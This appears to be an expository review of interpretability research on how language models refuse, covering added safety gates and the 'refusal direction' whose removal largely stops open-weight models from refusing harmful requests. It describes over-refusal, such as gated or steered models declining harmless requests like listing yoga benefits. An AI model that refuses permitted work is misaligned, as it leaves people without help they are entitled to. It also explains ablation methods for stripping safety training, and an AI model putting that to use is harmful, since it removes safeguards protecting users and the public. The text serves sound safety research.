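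*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, discusses the same division of labour, in which a probe that uses little compute makes a first check before a language model that uses more. It traces the approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, whose first stage used little compute and rejected the great majority of negative examples. Researchers have also built the whole sequence out of probes, each using more compute than the last.

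### A safety bit in the middle of the network

Researchers have gone further and built gates that change what the network itself does. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training leaves safety knowledge spread over billions of parameters "with no clear locus of control". They add a control for this reason, but their experiments do not test the claim. Researchers would have good reason to install a better gate even if an ordinary model already contained one that was undiscovered, or hard to read and operate from outside. The added gates are still useful for comparison because their designers know exactly where each one is and can set it by hand.

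Safe Transformer starts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already refuses some requests. Halfway up its layers, Feng and colleagues insert a module that reads the whole prompt and computes a score. If the score is above zero, the safety bit is 1 and the model should help. Otherwise the bit is 0 and the model should refuse. An added attention block passes the bit to the upper layers, and the bit stays fixed for the whole reply. The module also passes on several other bits, chosen at random, which turned out to affect wording and style.

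The researchers trained the module in two stages. They first trained it to distinguish 18,000 ordinary instructions from 18,000 unsafe prompts, with the rest of the model frozen. They then trained the upper layers to respond according to the bit, using 9,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt appeared twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a stock refusal and the bit set to 0. Because the prompt was the same both times, the model could select the correct reply only by using the bit.

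The resulting switch was very effective when Feng and colleagues tested it on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones. With the bit at 0, the model refused every request, including the harmless ones. With the bit at 1, it answered 95.2% of the harmless requests and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%.

That 39.0% matters because a checkpoint, by definition, must have every refusal pass through it. Setting the bit to 0 is enough to cause a refusal, but the refusals that Llama had learned earlier continued when the bit was set to 1, so even this purpose-built gate was not the only source of refusals.

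The switch worked much better than the module that controlled it. When the module set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe requests but answered only about 32% of the harmless ones. It refused "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. Yet the module had separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly on held-out prompts of the kind used in training. This is probably because the safe and unsafe training prompts also differed in subject and vocabulary, so the module could do well by reacting to alarming words, but that shortcut fails on XSTest.

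Feng and colleagues' full results show a higher success rate for attempts to obtain harmful answers than the 0–0.7% stated in their abstract. On average, about 2.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 24.1% for the original model, but in one setting between 18.6% and 20.4% did. A version of Llama that the researchers had only fine-tuned on helpful answers did better in that setting, at 5.8%. The added module also reduced the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 36.1% to 24.0%, even with the bit set to help.

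### A second output head

In *SafeSwitch*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a second output head for the model and left the layers of the network unchanged. The output head is the part that scores every possible next token. They trained the new one, the refusal head, on refusals written by GPT-4, so that it favours words that decline a request and explain why. Training it changes less than 6% of the model's parameters.

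Two small classifiers decide which head to use. The first estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the second estimates the probability that the model will comply with it. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

p(unsafe reply) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

SafeSwitch switches to the refusal head if the product of the two probabilities is above 0.5. For example, if a request has a 0.9 probability of being harmful and the model has a 0.8 probability of complying, the product is 0.72 and the refusal head takes over. If the probability of complying is only 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the ordinary head stays in place. The gate is designed to catch harmful requests that the model would otherwise have answered, and to leave its existing refusals alone. As with Safe Transformer, some refusals pass through the added gate and others do not.

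Han and colleagues let the model generate three tokens before the decision. These tokens improved the prediction of compliance, presumably because the opening of a reply often shows whether the model will comply. The classifier for harmful requests, however, did better before generation began.

The researchers compared three versions of each of four open-weight models: the original, the model with SafeSwitch, and the model with the refusal head permanently on. The harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench and the harmless ones from XSTest. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version answered.

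| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, SafeSwitch | Harmful, refusal head always on | Harmless, original | Harmless, SafeSwitch | Harmless, refusal head always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 73.5 | 62.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 40.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 74.0 | 54.0 | 30.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 79.0 | 55.5 | 2.0 |

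The refusal head causes most of the drop in harmful answers, and the classifiers reduce how often it blocks harmless requests. The classifiers made the most difference in Ministral-8B, which answered 2.0% of the harmless requests with the refusal head always on and 55.5% when the classifiers controlled it. But SafeSwitch still lowered every model's answer rate on harmless requests by at least nine percentage points. Han and colleagues suggest that the classifiers miss useful context because they read the activations at only one token. The four models' scores hardly changed on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge where few questions sound dangerous.

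SafeSwitch also changed the kind of refusal users received. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of refusals that included a reason or a constructive suggestion rose from 33% to 70%. The difference was small in Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, where about 95% of refusals already included an explanation.

The reductions in harmful answers depend partly on training the refusal head with material from the same tests used to measure them. Han and colleagues trained it on refusals to instructions from SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, two of their safety tests. When they trained Llama's refusal head on the TrustLLM material alone, the model answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, about half the original rate but more than four times the 6.6% it reached after training on both.

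## The refusal direction

Safe Transformer and SafeSwitch add gates to a model, but in 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that ordinary chat models already contain something that can work like a gate. They found a single direction in each of 13 open-weight models. Removing it largely ended refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This was the strongest early evidence for an internal safety checkpoint, and much of the later research starts from it. Later work has qualified the finding, for instance by showing that several different directions can control refusal in the same model.

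### Finding the direction

The models belonged to five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful requests, such as one for a guide to cheating in online exams, and 128 harmless ones, such as a question about how much sleep a person should get. They then took the difference of means:

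r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation over the harmful requests at one layer and one template token, and ν is the average over the harmless requests at the same layer and token. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to any single request and keeps the differences between the two groups.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the activations averaged (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. Their difference, r, is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), a pattern of length 1. The strength of this pattern is 6.2 in the harmful average and 1.2 in the harmless one.

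The researchers removed the direction with the projection described under ablation, h_new = h − (h · r̂) r̂, where h is the residual stream at one token. They applied it at every token and every layer, after both the attention heads and the feed-forward part, so that the direction could not reappear later in the network. They added the direction with h_new = h + r, at every token but at only one layer. In the example, this moves the harmless average from (2, 0) to (5, 4), which is the harmful average.

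Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate r. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them on a small separate set of requests. They considered only candidates that caused refusal when added and barely changed the model's response to harmless requests when removed, and from these they kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only suppress the words that refusals begin with.

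### Removing it and adding it

The main test of removing the direction used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including harassment, fraud and invasions of privacy. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction from Llama-3 8B cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a judge model rated safe from 97% to 15%. The share rated safe stayed higher because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, an altered Llama-3 70B, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round.

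With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to repeat one, so the removal did not simply block stock phrases. When they listed five requests and asked which ones it should accept, it also accepted the same two and rejected the same three as the original model, although the reasons it gave made little sense. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model can lose the tendency to refuse while keeping information about which requests it should refuse.

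In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. This made Gemma 7B refuse to list three health benefits of yoga and some verbs in the present continuous. The stated reasons were that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that listing the verbs would be illegal and unethical.

The effect of adding the direction varied widely between models. On the requests used to choose candidates, the average score for Llama-3 8B corresponds to a probability above 99.9% that a reply to a harmless request would open like a refusal, compared with about 53% for Llama-3 70B.

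### What "necessary and sufficient" covers

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They chose it by searching through many candidates, but this does not make the claim circular, because they tested the chosen direction on new requests. Since the search kept the best candidate, it can only establish that at least one direction works. The researchers describe their result as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to extract such a direction, and say their method is probably not the best.

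The tests also covered only clear cases. The researchers used the probable first word of a model's reply to filter out harmful requests it was likely to answer and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. Refusal of borderline requests might depend on something other than the refusal direction.

Llama-2's default system prompt, a text that a developer places before the conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful and unethical content. When this prompt was present, removing the direction worked far less well in the Llama-2 models, which still gave no harmful answer to most of the requests in a second test set. The prompt's wording cannot fully explain this, because Qwen models given the same text showed no comparable effect. Something other than this direction can therefore also prevent harmful answers in Llama-2, which counts against the condition that every refusal passes through the checkpoint.

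The model may have been following an instruction to refuse. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared such refusals with ordinary safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding and removing up to five directions at once. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and more brought little improvement, as expected from the 2024 study. They then told the models to refuse everything and asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Directions drawn from safety refusals did not fully control these refusals, and even five directions drawn from non-safety refusals did not control them reliably.

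A model that refuses to explain fission because it was instructed to refuse is not refusing for safety reasons, so this is not evidence against a safety checkpoint. But it makes "refusal direction" a misleading name, because a model can decline a request without using this direction.

The name "refusal direction" may also be wrong because the harmful and harmless requests differed in subject and tone as well as in whether the model should refuse them. A difference of means captures all of these differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

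They also looked for the direction in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. In the four pairs of base and chat models they compared, both models' activations resembled the direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, so in them the direction cannot be a verdict that the model should refuse. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches the model to use an existing representation for refusal. If so, the direction fits the first condition for a checkpoint less well than its name implies, because that condition requires a verdict distinct from the network's understanding of the request.

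### A signal, not a place

Removing a direction at every layer and every token identifies a signal that refusal depends on, but it doesn't show where the signal is produced or how many components produce it or respond to it. Similarly, if engineers cancelled one pitch of sound throughout a building and people no longer left when the fire alarm went off, the engineers would learn that people respond to that pitch, but not where the alarm is or whether there is more than one.

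The layer where researchers measure the refusal direction doesn't reliably show where it originates, because a pattern measured at one layer may have come from any layer below it. The best candidate direction came from about a quarter of the way up the network in Llama-2 70B and more than three-quarters of the way up in Qwen 72B. Locating the source requires other experiments, such as removing the direction one layer at a time.

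Researchers have had more success tracing what happens after the direction is added. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, treated the later part of the network as a set of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of another. They added the direction, reset most of the connections to their ordinary values, and measured how much of the effect on the model's replies remained. To keep 85% of the effect, they needed about 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B, and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen3-8B. In a control run on the first two models, randomly chosen sets twice as large kept less than 10%. The effect does therefore run through a particular part of the network, but 16,100 connections are too many to call a small, identifiable location.

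Cheng and colleagues also held all the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens at their ordinary values, and the added direction lost only about 9% of its effect. It therefore acts mainly by changing the information that the heads copy from those tokens, and through the feed-forward parts. The model uses the same heads and feed-forward parts for everything else it writes.

### The same direction without attention

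If the signal depended on a special arrangement of attention heads, models without attention should lack it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked for it in Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, which have no attention heads and instead update a running summary of the text as they process it. They also looked for it in Zamba2, which combines such a summary with some attention.

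The researchers ran two models on the same prompts and calculated the rotation that best aligned their activations. They used this rotation to carry the refusal direction from an attention-based model, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, into the other model, and removed it there. A rotation turns a set of activations without changing its shape, so it could do little to create a refusal direction that the second model didn't already have. As a check, they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, and a harm probe carried across with it did worse than chance.

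The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which a judge model rated the reply unsafe. For the random control, Bosco and Srinivasan carried over a random direction in the same way. For Zamba2, they removed the direction from either the Mamba parts, which keep the running summary, or the attention parts.

| Altered model | Source of the direction | Before | Carried-over direction removed | Random direction removed |
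|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba parts | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention parts | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

The result is clearest in Falcon-Mamba, where the carried-over direction had about as much effect as the model's own (41.5%) and a random one had none. In RWKV-6, removing a random direction made the model give unsafe replies to almost a third of requests, so much of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in general. The researchers could test only one safety-trained version each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2, and they regard the result for Zamba2's attention parts as inconclusive.

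Even Falcon-Mamba still gave no unsafe reply to more than half of the harmful requests after the researchers removed its own refusal direction. The direction matters in that model, but it is not the only thing that keeps the model from giving harmful answers.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether it matters where in the network they add the direction. They added it to make models refuse when users tried to get round their safety training, and compared adding the same direction at the same strength to a component's output and to the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba, 6% of the attempts succeeded in both cases. In Mistral-7B, 15% succeeded when they added it to a component's output and 23% when they added it to the residual stream, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when they measured the direction in the residual stream instead of in a component's output, adding it at that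 strength made the text incoherent. The effect depended much more on where they measured the direction than on where they added it, which again fits a signal better than a gate at a fixed point.

### Effects on other abilities

A checkpoint should affect refusal and little else. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on the models with and without the direction. Removing it lowered scores on general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics by less than one percentage point on average. The largest drop was in Qwen 7B's score on school mathematics problems, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

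The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, on which all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower. When a question assumed that the government hides the truth about alien spacecraft, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the assumption, while the altered one offered reasons for the secrecy. Correcting a false premise differs from refusing, but both seem to rely on something that the intervention removed. The researchers note that many of the test's questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

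They also caution that every measure of a model's coherence is flawed. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that such tests leave out the most likely side effects. They distinguish three questions: whether an intervention preserves general abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviour, and whether that behaviour survives unusual or hostile prompts. They say the 2024 study checked only the first.

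Goyal and Daumé applied all three tests to methods that steer a model to stop refusing harmless requests, including one based on a difference of means. Steering preserved the models' general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests. But it also made them substantially easier to manipulate with prompts written to get round their safety training, a change the standard tests would not have detected.

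There is better evidence that the refusal direction is separate from a model's knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) reports results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. With open-ended versions of the questions, however, removing it made the model less likely to refuse those it usually refused.

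### Is it a switch?

A switch has an "off" position, but for a direction it is not obvious what "off" should mean. In the two-number example, the strength averages 6.2 on harmful requests and 1.2 on harmless ones, and ablation sets it to zero, which is typical of neither. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed setting it to the harmless average instead:

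h_new = h − (h · r̂) r̂ + (ν · r̂) r̂

The last term restores the strength that harmless requests normally have, 1.2 in the example. In a model of the RWKV family, plain removal reduced the output to strings of stray characters, while removal with this correction produced fluent text. That model could not work properly at a strength of zero, so zero did not represent the absence of refusal.

The 2024 experiments compared models only with and without the direction, so they could not show the effect of intermediate strengths. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested those strengths in eight models from four families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Its direction is related to the one from 2024 but comes from a different comparison. The researchers appended either an alarming word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one, such as "garden", to the same prompts and averaged the resulting differences in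 activations. They then added or subtracted varying amounts of this average difference at the last two tokens before the reply.

In every model, adding the full dose of the refusal direction raised the refusal rate on unmodified prompts by 4 to 39 percentage points, and subtracting it from prompts with an alarming word at the end lowered the rate by 9 to 28 points. Half the dose always had a smaller effect of the same kind. Random directions of equal size changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points. The researchers also strengthened a random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the refusal direction did, and it still had less effect on refusal.

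The tests on Qwen3.5-4B covered a wider range of doses. This model refused 88.6% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Subtracting the direction at the smallest dose lowered that rate by 2.9 points, and a dose six times as large lowered it by 21.5. Adding the direction at three increasing doses raised the rate by 2.4, 5.3 and 6.2 points, with the gains shrinking as the rate approached 100%. The model initially refused 98.6% of harmful requests, and even the largest subtraction lowered this by only 4.1 points. That drop is far smaller than the near-total loss of refusal found in 2024, although the two interventions use different directions and alter different amounts of the network.

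Results like these fit a gradual mechanism better than an on-off one, but an average can hide what happens to individual requests. If each request had its own sharp threshold, a stronger intervention would push more requests past their thresholds, and the overall rate would still rise smoothly.

A smoothly varying score can also produce behaviour that looks almost all-or-nothing. If a request starts with a refusal score d of −4 and each dose adds 2, the probability of refusal rises from about 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%.

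If the software always picks the most probable token, the change is even sharper, because the reply flips as soon as a refusal word becomes the most probable. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a flip as a "competition threshold". The paper covers questions that a model had answered wrongly rather than harmful requests, but the final choice between tokens works the same way in both cases.

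How steeply refusal rises also depends on the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusal rose steeply as researchers strengthened directions drawn from safety and content-policy refusals. It rose more gradually with directions drawn from refusals in which the model lacked an ability or the request lacked detail. In both groups, refusals of harmless requests increased along with refusals of harmful ones. At high strengths the directions had almost the same effects, so an experiment that tests only high strengths can make quite different directions look like a single mechanism.

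## One refusal direction or several

A checkpoint would have to handle every safety refusal. The experiments that established the refusal direction used a broad mixture of harmful requests, so that direction could be the one mechanism behind all refusals or an average of several. To find out which, researchers have sorted refusals by kind, searched for other directions that control refusal, and examined the refusals that remain after they remove a direction.

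### Eleven sets of refusals

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used 11 sets of requests from four existing benchmarks. Six sets cover safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that a model should decline for other reasons: they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The eleventh set comes from XSTest. For each set, the researchers took the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 requests it refused and on 32 harmless ones it answered.

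They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives 0.012 as the value expected by chance for a model whose residual stream holds 4,096 numbers.

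In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different sets typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Most of the directions are therefore related but distinct. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind of refusal had average cosines above 0.95. The safety and content-policy directions were also more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

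Differences in topic may explain part of the pattern. Ten of the sets shared one pool of harmless requests, so the differences between their directions came from the refused requests, which varied in topic as well as in the reason for refusing.

Another comparison suggests that these directions capture more than refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction by comparing harmless requests that the model needlessly refused with harmless requests that it answered. Its cosine with the usual direction, which is computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, was only about 0.10. If both directions represented only refusal, the cosine should have been much higher. However, the needless-refusal direction varied more between samples, and its cosine with a refusal direction from XSTest was higher, at 0.39.

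### How a model refuses, and whether it does

Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when the researchers added them. The test used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the unaltered model refused half of each. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92% of both groups. Most directions had a similar effect in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, but the one for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

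Lower strengths are more informative. At a moderate strength, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength to produce nearly the same rates, 100% and 66%. The directions need different strengths, but when they produce similar refusal rates on harmful requests, they also produce similar rates on harmless ones.

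Joad and colleagues conclude that the choice of refusal direction affects how a model refuses more than whether it does. In sample replies to a question about stealing money from an old woman, one direction led the model to explain that it was an AI and could not steal, and another led it to add that it was not a lawyer.

The counts support this best in Gemma. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited its own limitations. In Llama, the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds (48%). Each count covers only 25 prompts.

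*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives similar examples from Gemma-2-9B. When a user asked for its system prompt, the unaltered model declined because the information was confidential. With one component of the refusal direction added, it declined because sharing the prompt would be "irresponsible and harmful". But in two other examples, only the altered reply opened with a refusal, so this component affects more than wording.

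### Removing one direction, or a mixture

When Joad and colleagues removed the general safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the four non-safety sets. The remaining refusals show that refusal in general has more than one source, but they don't show that safety refusals do.

A second test pooled requests from all 11 sets that each model normally refused, between 203 and 232 per model. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the model stopped refusing after the researchers removed a direction. They built the mixed direction from requests in all 11 sets.

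| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the collapse in the first test. About 65% of the pooled requests concerned safety or content policy, so if removing the general safety direction had ended those refusals, the values in the top row should be far higher. The two tests used different prompts, and the 30–50% figure is best treated as rough. The choice of direction may also matter, because Arditi and colleagues searched many layers and tokens for the direction that worked best, while Joad and colleagues used one layer and token per model for all their sets.

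The mixed direction is the strongest evidence here for a common route, because removing that single pattern stopped most refusals in every model. But removing a mixed direction can also weaken signals that are unrelated to each other. Suppose two refusal signals lie at right angles, and a request activates only the first, giving (4, 0). The average of the two directions, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, 0.71). Removing it leaves (2, −2), which halves the first signal, and it would also halve the second signal in a request that activated only that one.

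This effect shrinks as the number of signals grows. With 11 unrelated signals, removing the average would take away only one-eleventh of each, which is probably too little to explain the bottom row. If the directions instead had cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average would have a cosine of about 0.74 with each, and removing it would take away about 55% of each. The mixed direction's success therefore suggests that the signals overlap substantially, though they need not be identical.

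### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues looked for the source of the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active features. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation h as a sum:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. Researchers can read the texts where a feature is active and try to work out what it represents.

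The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each of the 11 sets, the researchers listed the 1,000 features whose activity was most skewed towards refused requests rather than answered ones. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Other features appeared in only one or a few lists and matched particular styles, such as short replies claiming not to understand, or particular subjects, such as legal disclaimers. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of shared features and specialised ones.

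Lists of 1,000 features may include many with little influence on refusal. But adding a direction built from only ten features per set did raise refusal, and randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The meaning of a shared feature is also uncertain. A language model labelled one feature as concerning harmful public communications when given one group of examples, and as concerning requests for unsupported media when given another. Two kinds of refusal could therefore both involve this feature without relying on the same judgement about harm.

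### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues controlled for subject matter more closely in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts, with the same topic and form within each group. One template is a question about how to find a phone number. The number belongs either to someone who does not exist, so the model cannot know it, or to a real person whose privacy the model should protect. Each of these two prompts has a control with nearly the same wording that the model can properly answer.

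The researchers subtracted each control's activations from those of its refused partner and averaged the differences to get one direction for ignorance and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models (three chat models and a retrained version of each). These values are higher than most of the cosine similarities between Joad and colleagues' sets, perhaps because matching the prompts removed differences in topic.

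Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a cosine of 0.92–0.95 with the line midway between them, and they take this as evidence of a dominant common component. But this figure follows arithmetically from the cosine between the two directions, so it adds no new evidence. Two directions with a cosine of 0.75 always have a cosine of √((1 + 0.75)/2) ≈ 0.94 with their midpoint, and even two directions at right angles would have a cosine of 0.71 with theirs.

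Son and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on one kind of refusal could recognise the other. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that safety refusals rely mostly on the component that both kinds share, while refusals from ignorance depend more on something specific to them.

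They also measured which words each direction makes more probable. The common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and it became pronounced only in the last layers. They therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. But the gap between the two probes was present from the early layers, so the network distinguishes the two kinds of refusal to some extent before it supposedly specifies the reason.

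If this account is right, it supports the idea of a common route to refusal but weakens the case for calling that route a safety checkpoint. A signal that also rises when the model is asked about someone it has no information about looks more like a general tendency to decline than a check for unsafe requests.

A direction may also reflect little more than the words a model is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a direction in Qwen3-1.7B for refusing when the model doesn't know the answer, as distinct from the safety direction. But nearly all of these refusals opened by mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff date, and the direction mainly tracked that opening. Two kinds of refusal could therefore have different directions just because they use different stock phrases.

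### Concept cones

Joad and colleagues started from kinds of refusal and derived a direction for each. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead specified what a refusal direction should do and searched for directions that did it. Adding more of the direction should make the model increasingly likely to refuse. Removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. The search started from a random direction and repeatedly adjusted it to meet these goals better, much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

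Directions found this way had fewer side effects than a difference of means. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% unaltered, 52.8% with the difference of means removed and 56.7% with the direction from the search removed. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average with the direction from the search. Some of the damage seen in earlier experiments therefore came from how researchers had extracted the direction, and refusal may be easier to separate from other abilities than it appeared in those experiments.

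The researchers then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of all the directions one can make by adding positive amounts of a few basis directions that lie at right angles to one another:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

With two basis directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter-plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The cone excludes negative amounts of a basis direction because reversing a direction that strengthens refusal would tend to weaken it.

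The search for a cone adjusted all the basis directions together and tested random mixtures of them at each step. Wollschläger and colleagues then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions in a cone became even less effective as they added dimensions, and the decline was faster in smaller models.

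These models therefore have no unique refusal direction, but a cone does not prove that they have several refusal mechanisms. A single signal could lie in the middle of a five-dimensional cone, with a cosine of about 0.45 to each basis direction. Removing any one of those directions would then weaken the signal by only a fifth, so this explanation works only if a modest reduction is enough to stop a refusal.

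### What independence adds to a right angle

If two directions lie at right angles, removing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at that point in the network. The two can still affect each other in later layers, because a component there may respond to one direction by adding the other to the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, and removing either weakened the other in later layers.

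They therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions a and b meet it if removing b leaves the cosine between the activations and a unchanged at every layer, and removing a likewise leaves the cosine with b unchanged:

cos(h, a) = cos(h without b, a), and cos(h, b) = cos(h without a, b)

The researchers added a penalty for violating these equations and searched again. They found several directions that were approximately independent of the usual refusal direction and of one another. Removing any of them had more effect than removing a random direction, although each new one tended to have less effect than the ones before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four stopped more than removing the usual direction alone. Removing several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce a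 similar improvement, which suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of the process.

The search could have found directions that affect refusal when a researcher intervenes on them but that no text activates. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by optimising text to weaken one of the independent directions. They succeeded, which shows that the direction responds to input text, but does not establish that the model relies on it for ordinary refusals. They also acknowledge that optimising every direction towards the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

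### Features that act as backups

If a model still refuses after an ablation, it seems to have another route to refusal, but that route may be a backup that normally does nothing. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, found signs of such backups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to look for sets of features whose removal stopped a model from refusing harmful prompts, and identified 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

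Many of these features were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter, yet leaving them in place reduced the number of harmful answers. With the full sets removed, Llama gave harmful answers to about 70% of 861 prompts, or roughly 600. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number fell to 372. In Gemma it fell from roughly 280 to 103. Prakash and colleagues propose that removing the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and keep the refusal going. They call these "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

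The backups may not be specific to safety. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the fixed tokens around the request after the other features were removed, almost always on the token that marks the start of the text. Their automatically generated descriptions often concerned punctuation or programming, so they could be general-purpose features that react when the network is disturbed. Counts of features are also unreliable, since the paper cites evidence that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data may share only about 30% of their features. A control experiment does show that the choice of features matters, since removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

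Backup features make even a successful ablation harder to interpret. If a model stops refusing only after researchers remove hundreds of features, those features could all belong to one mechanism, with some serving as backups for others, or they could belong to several mechanisms.

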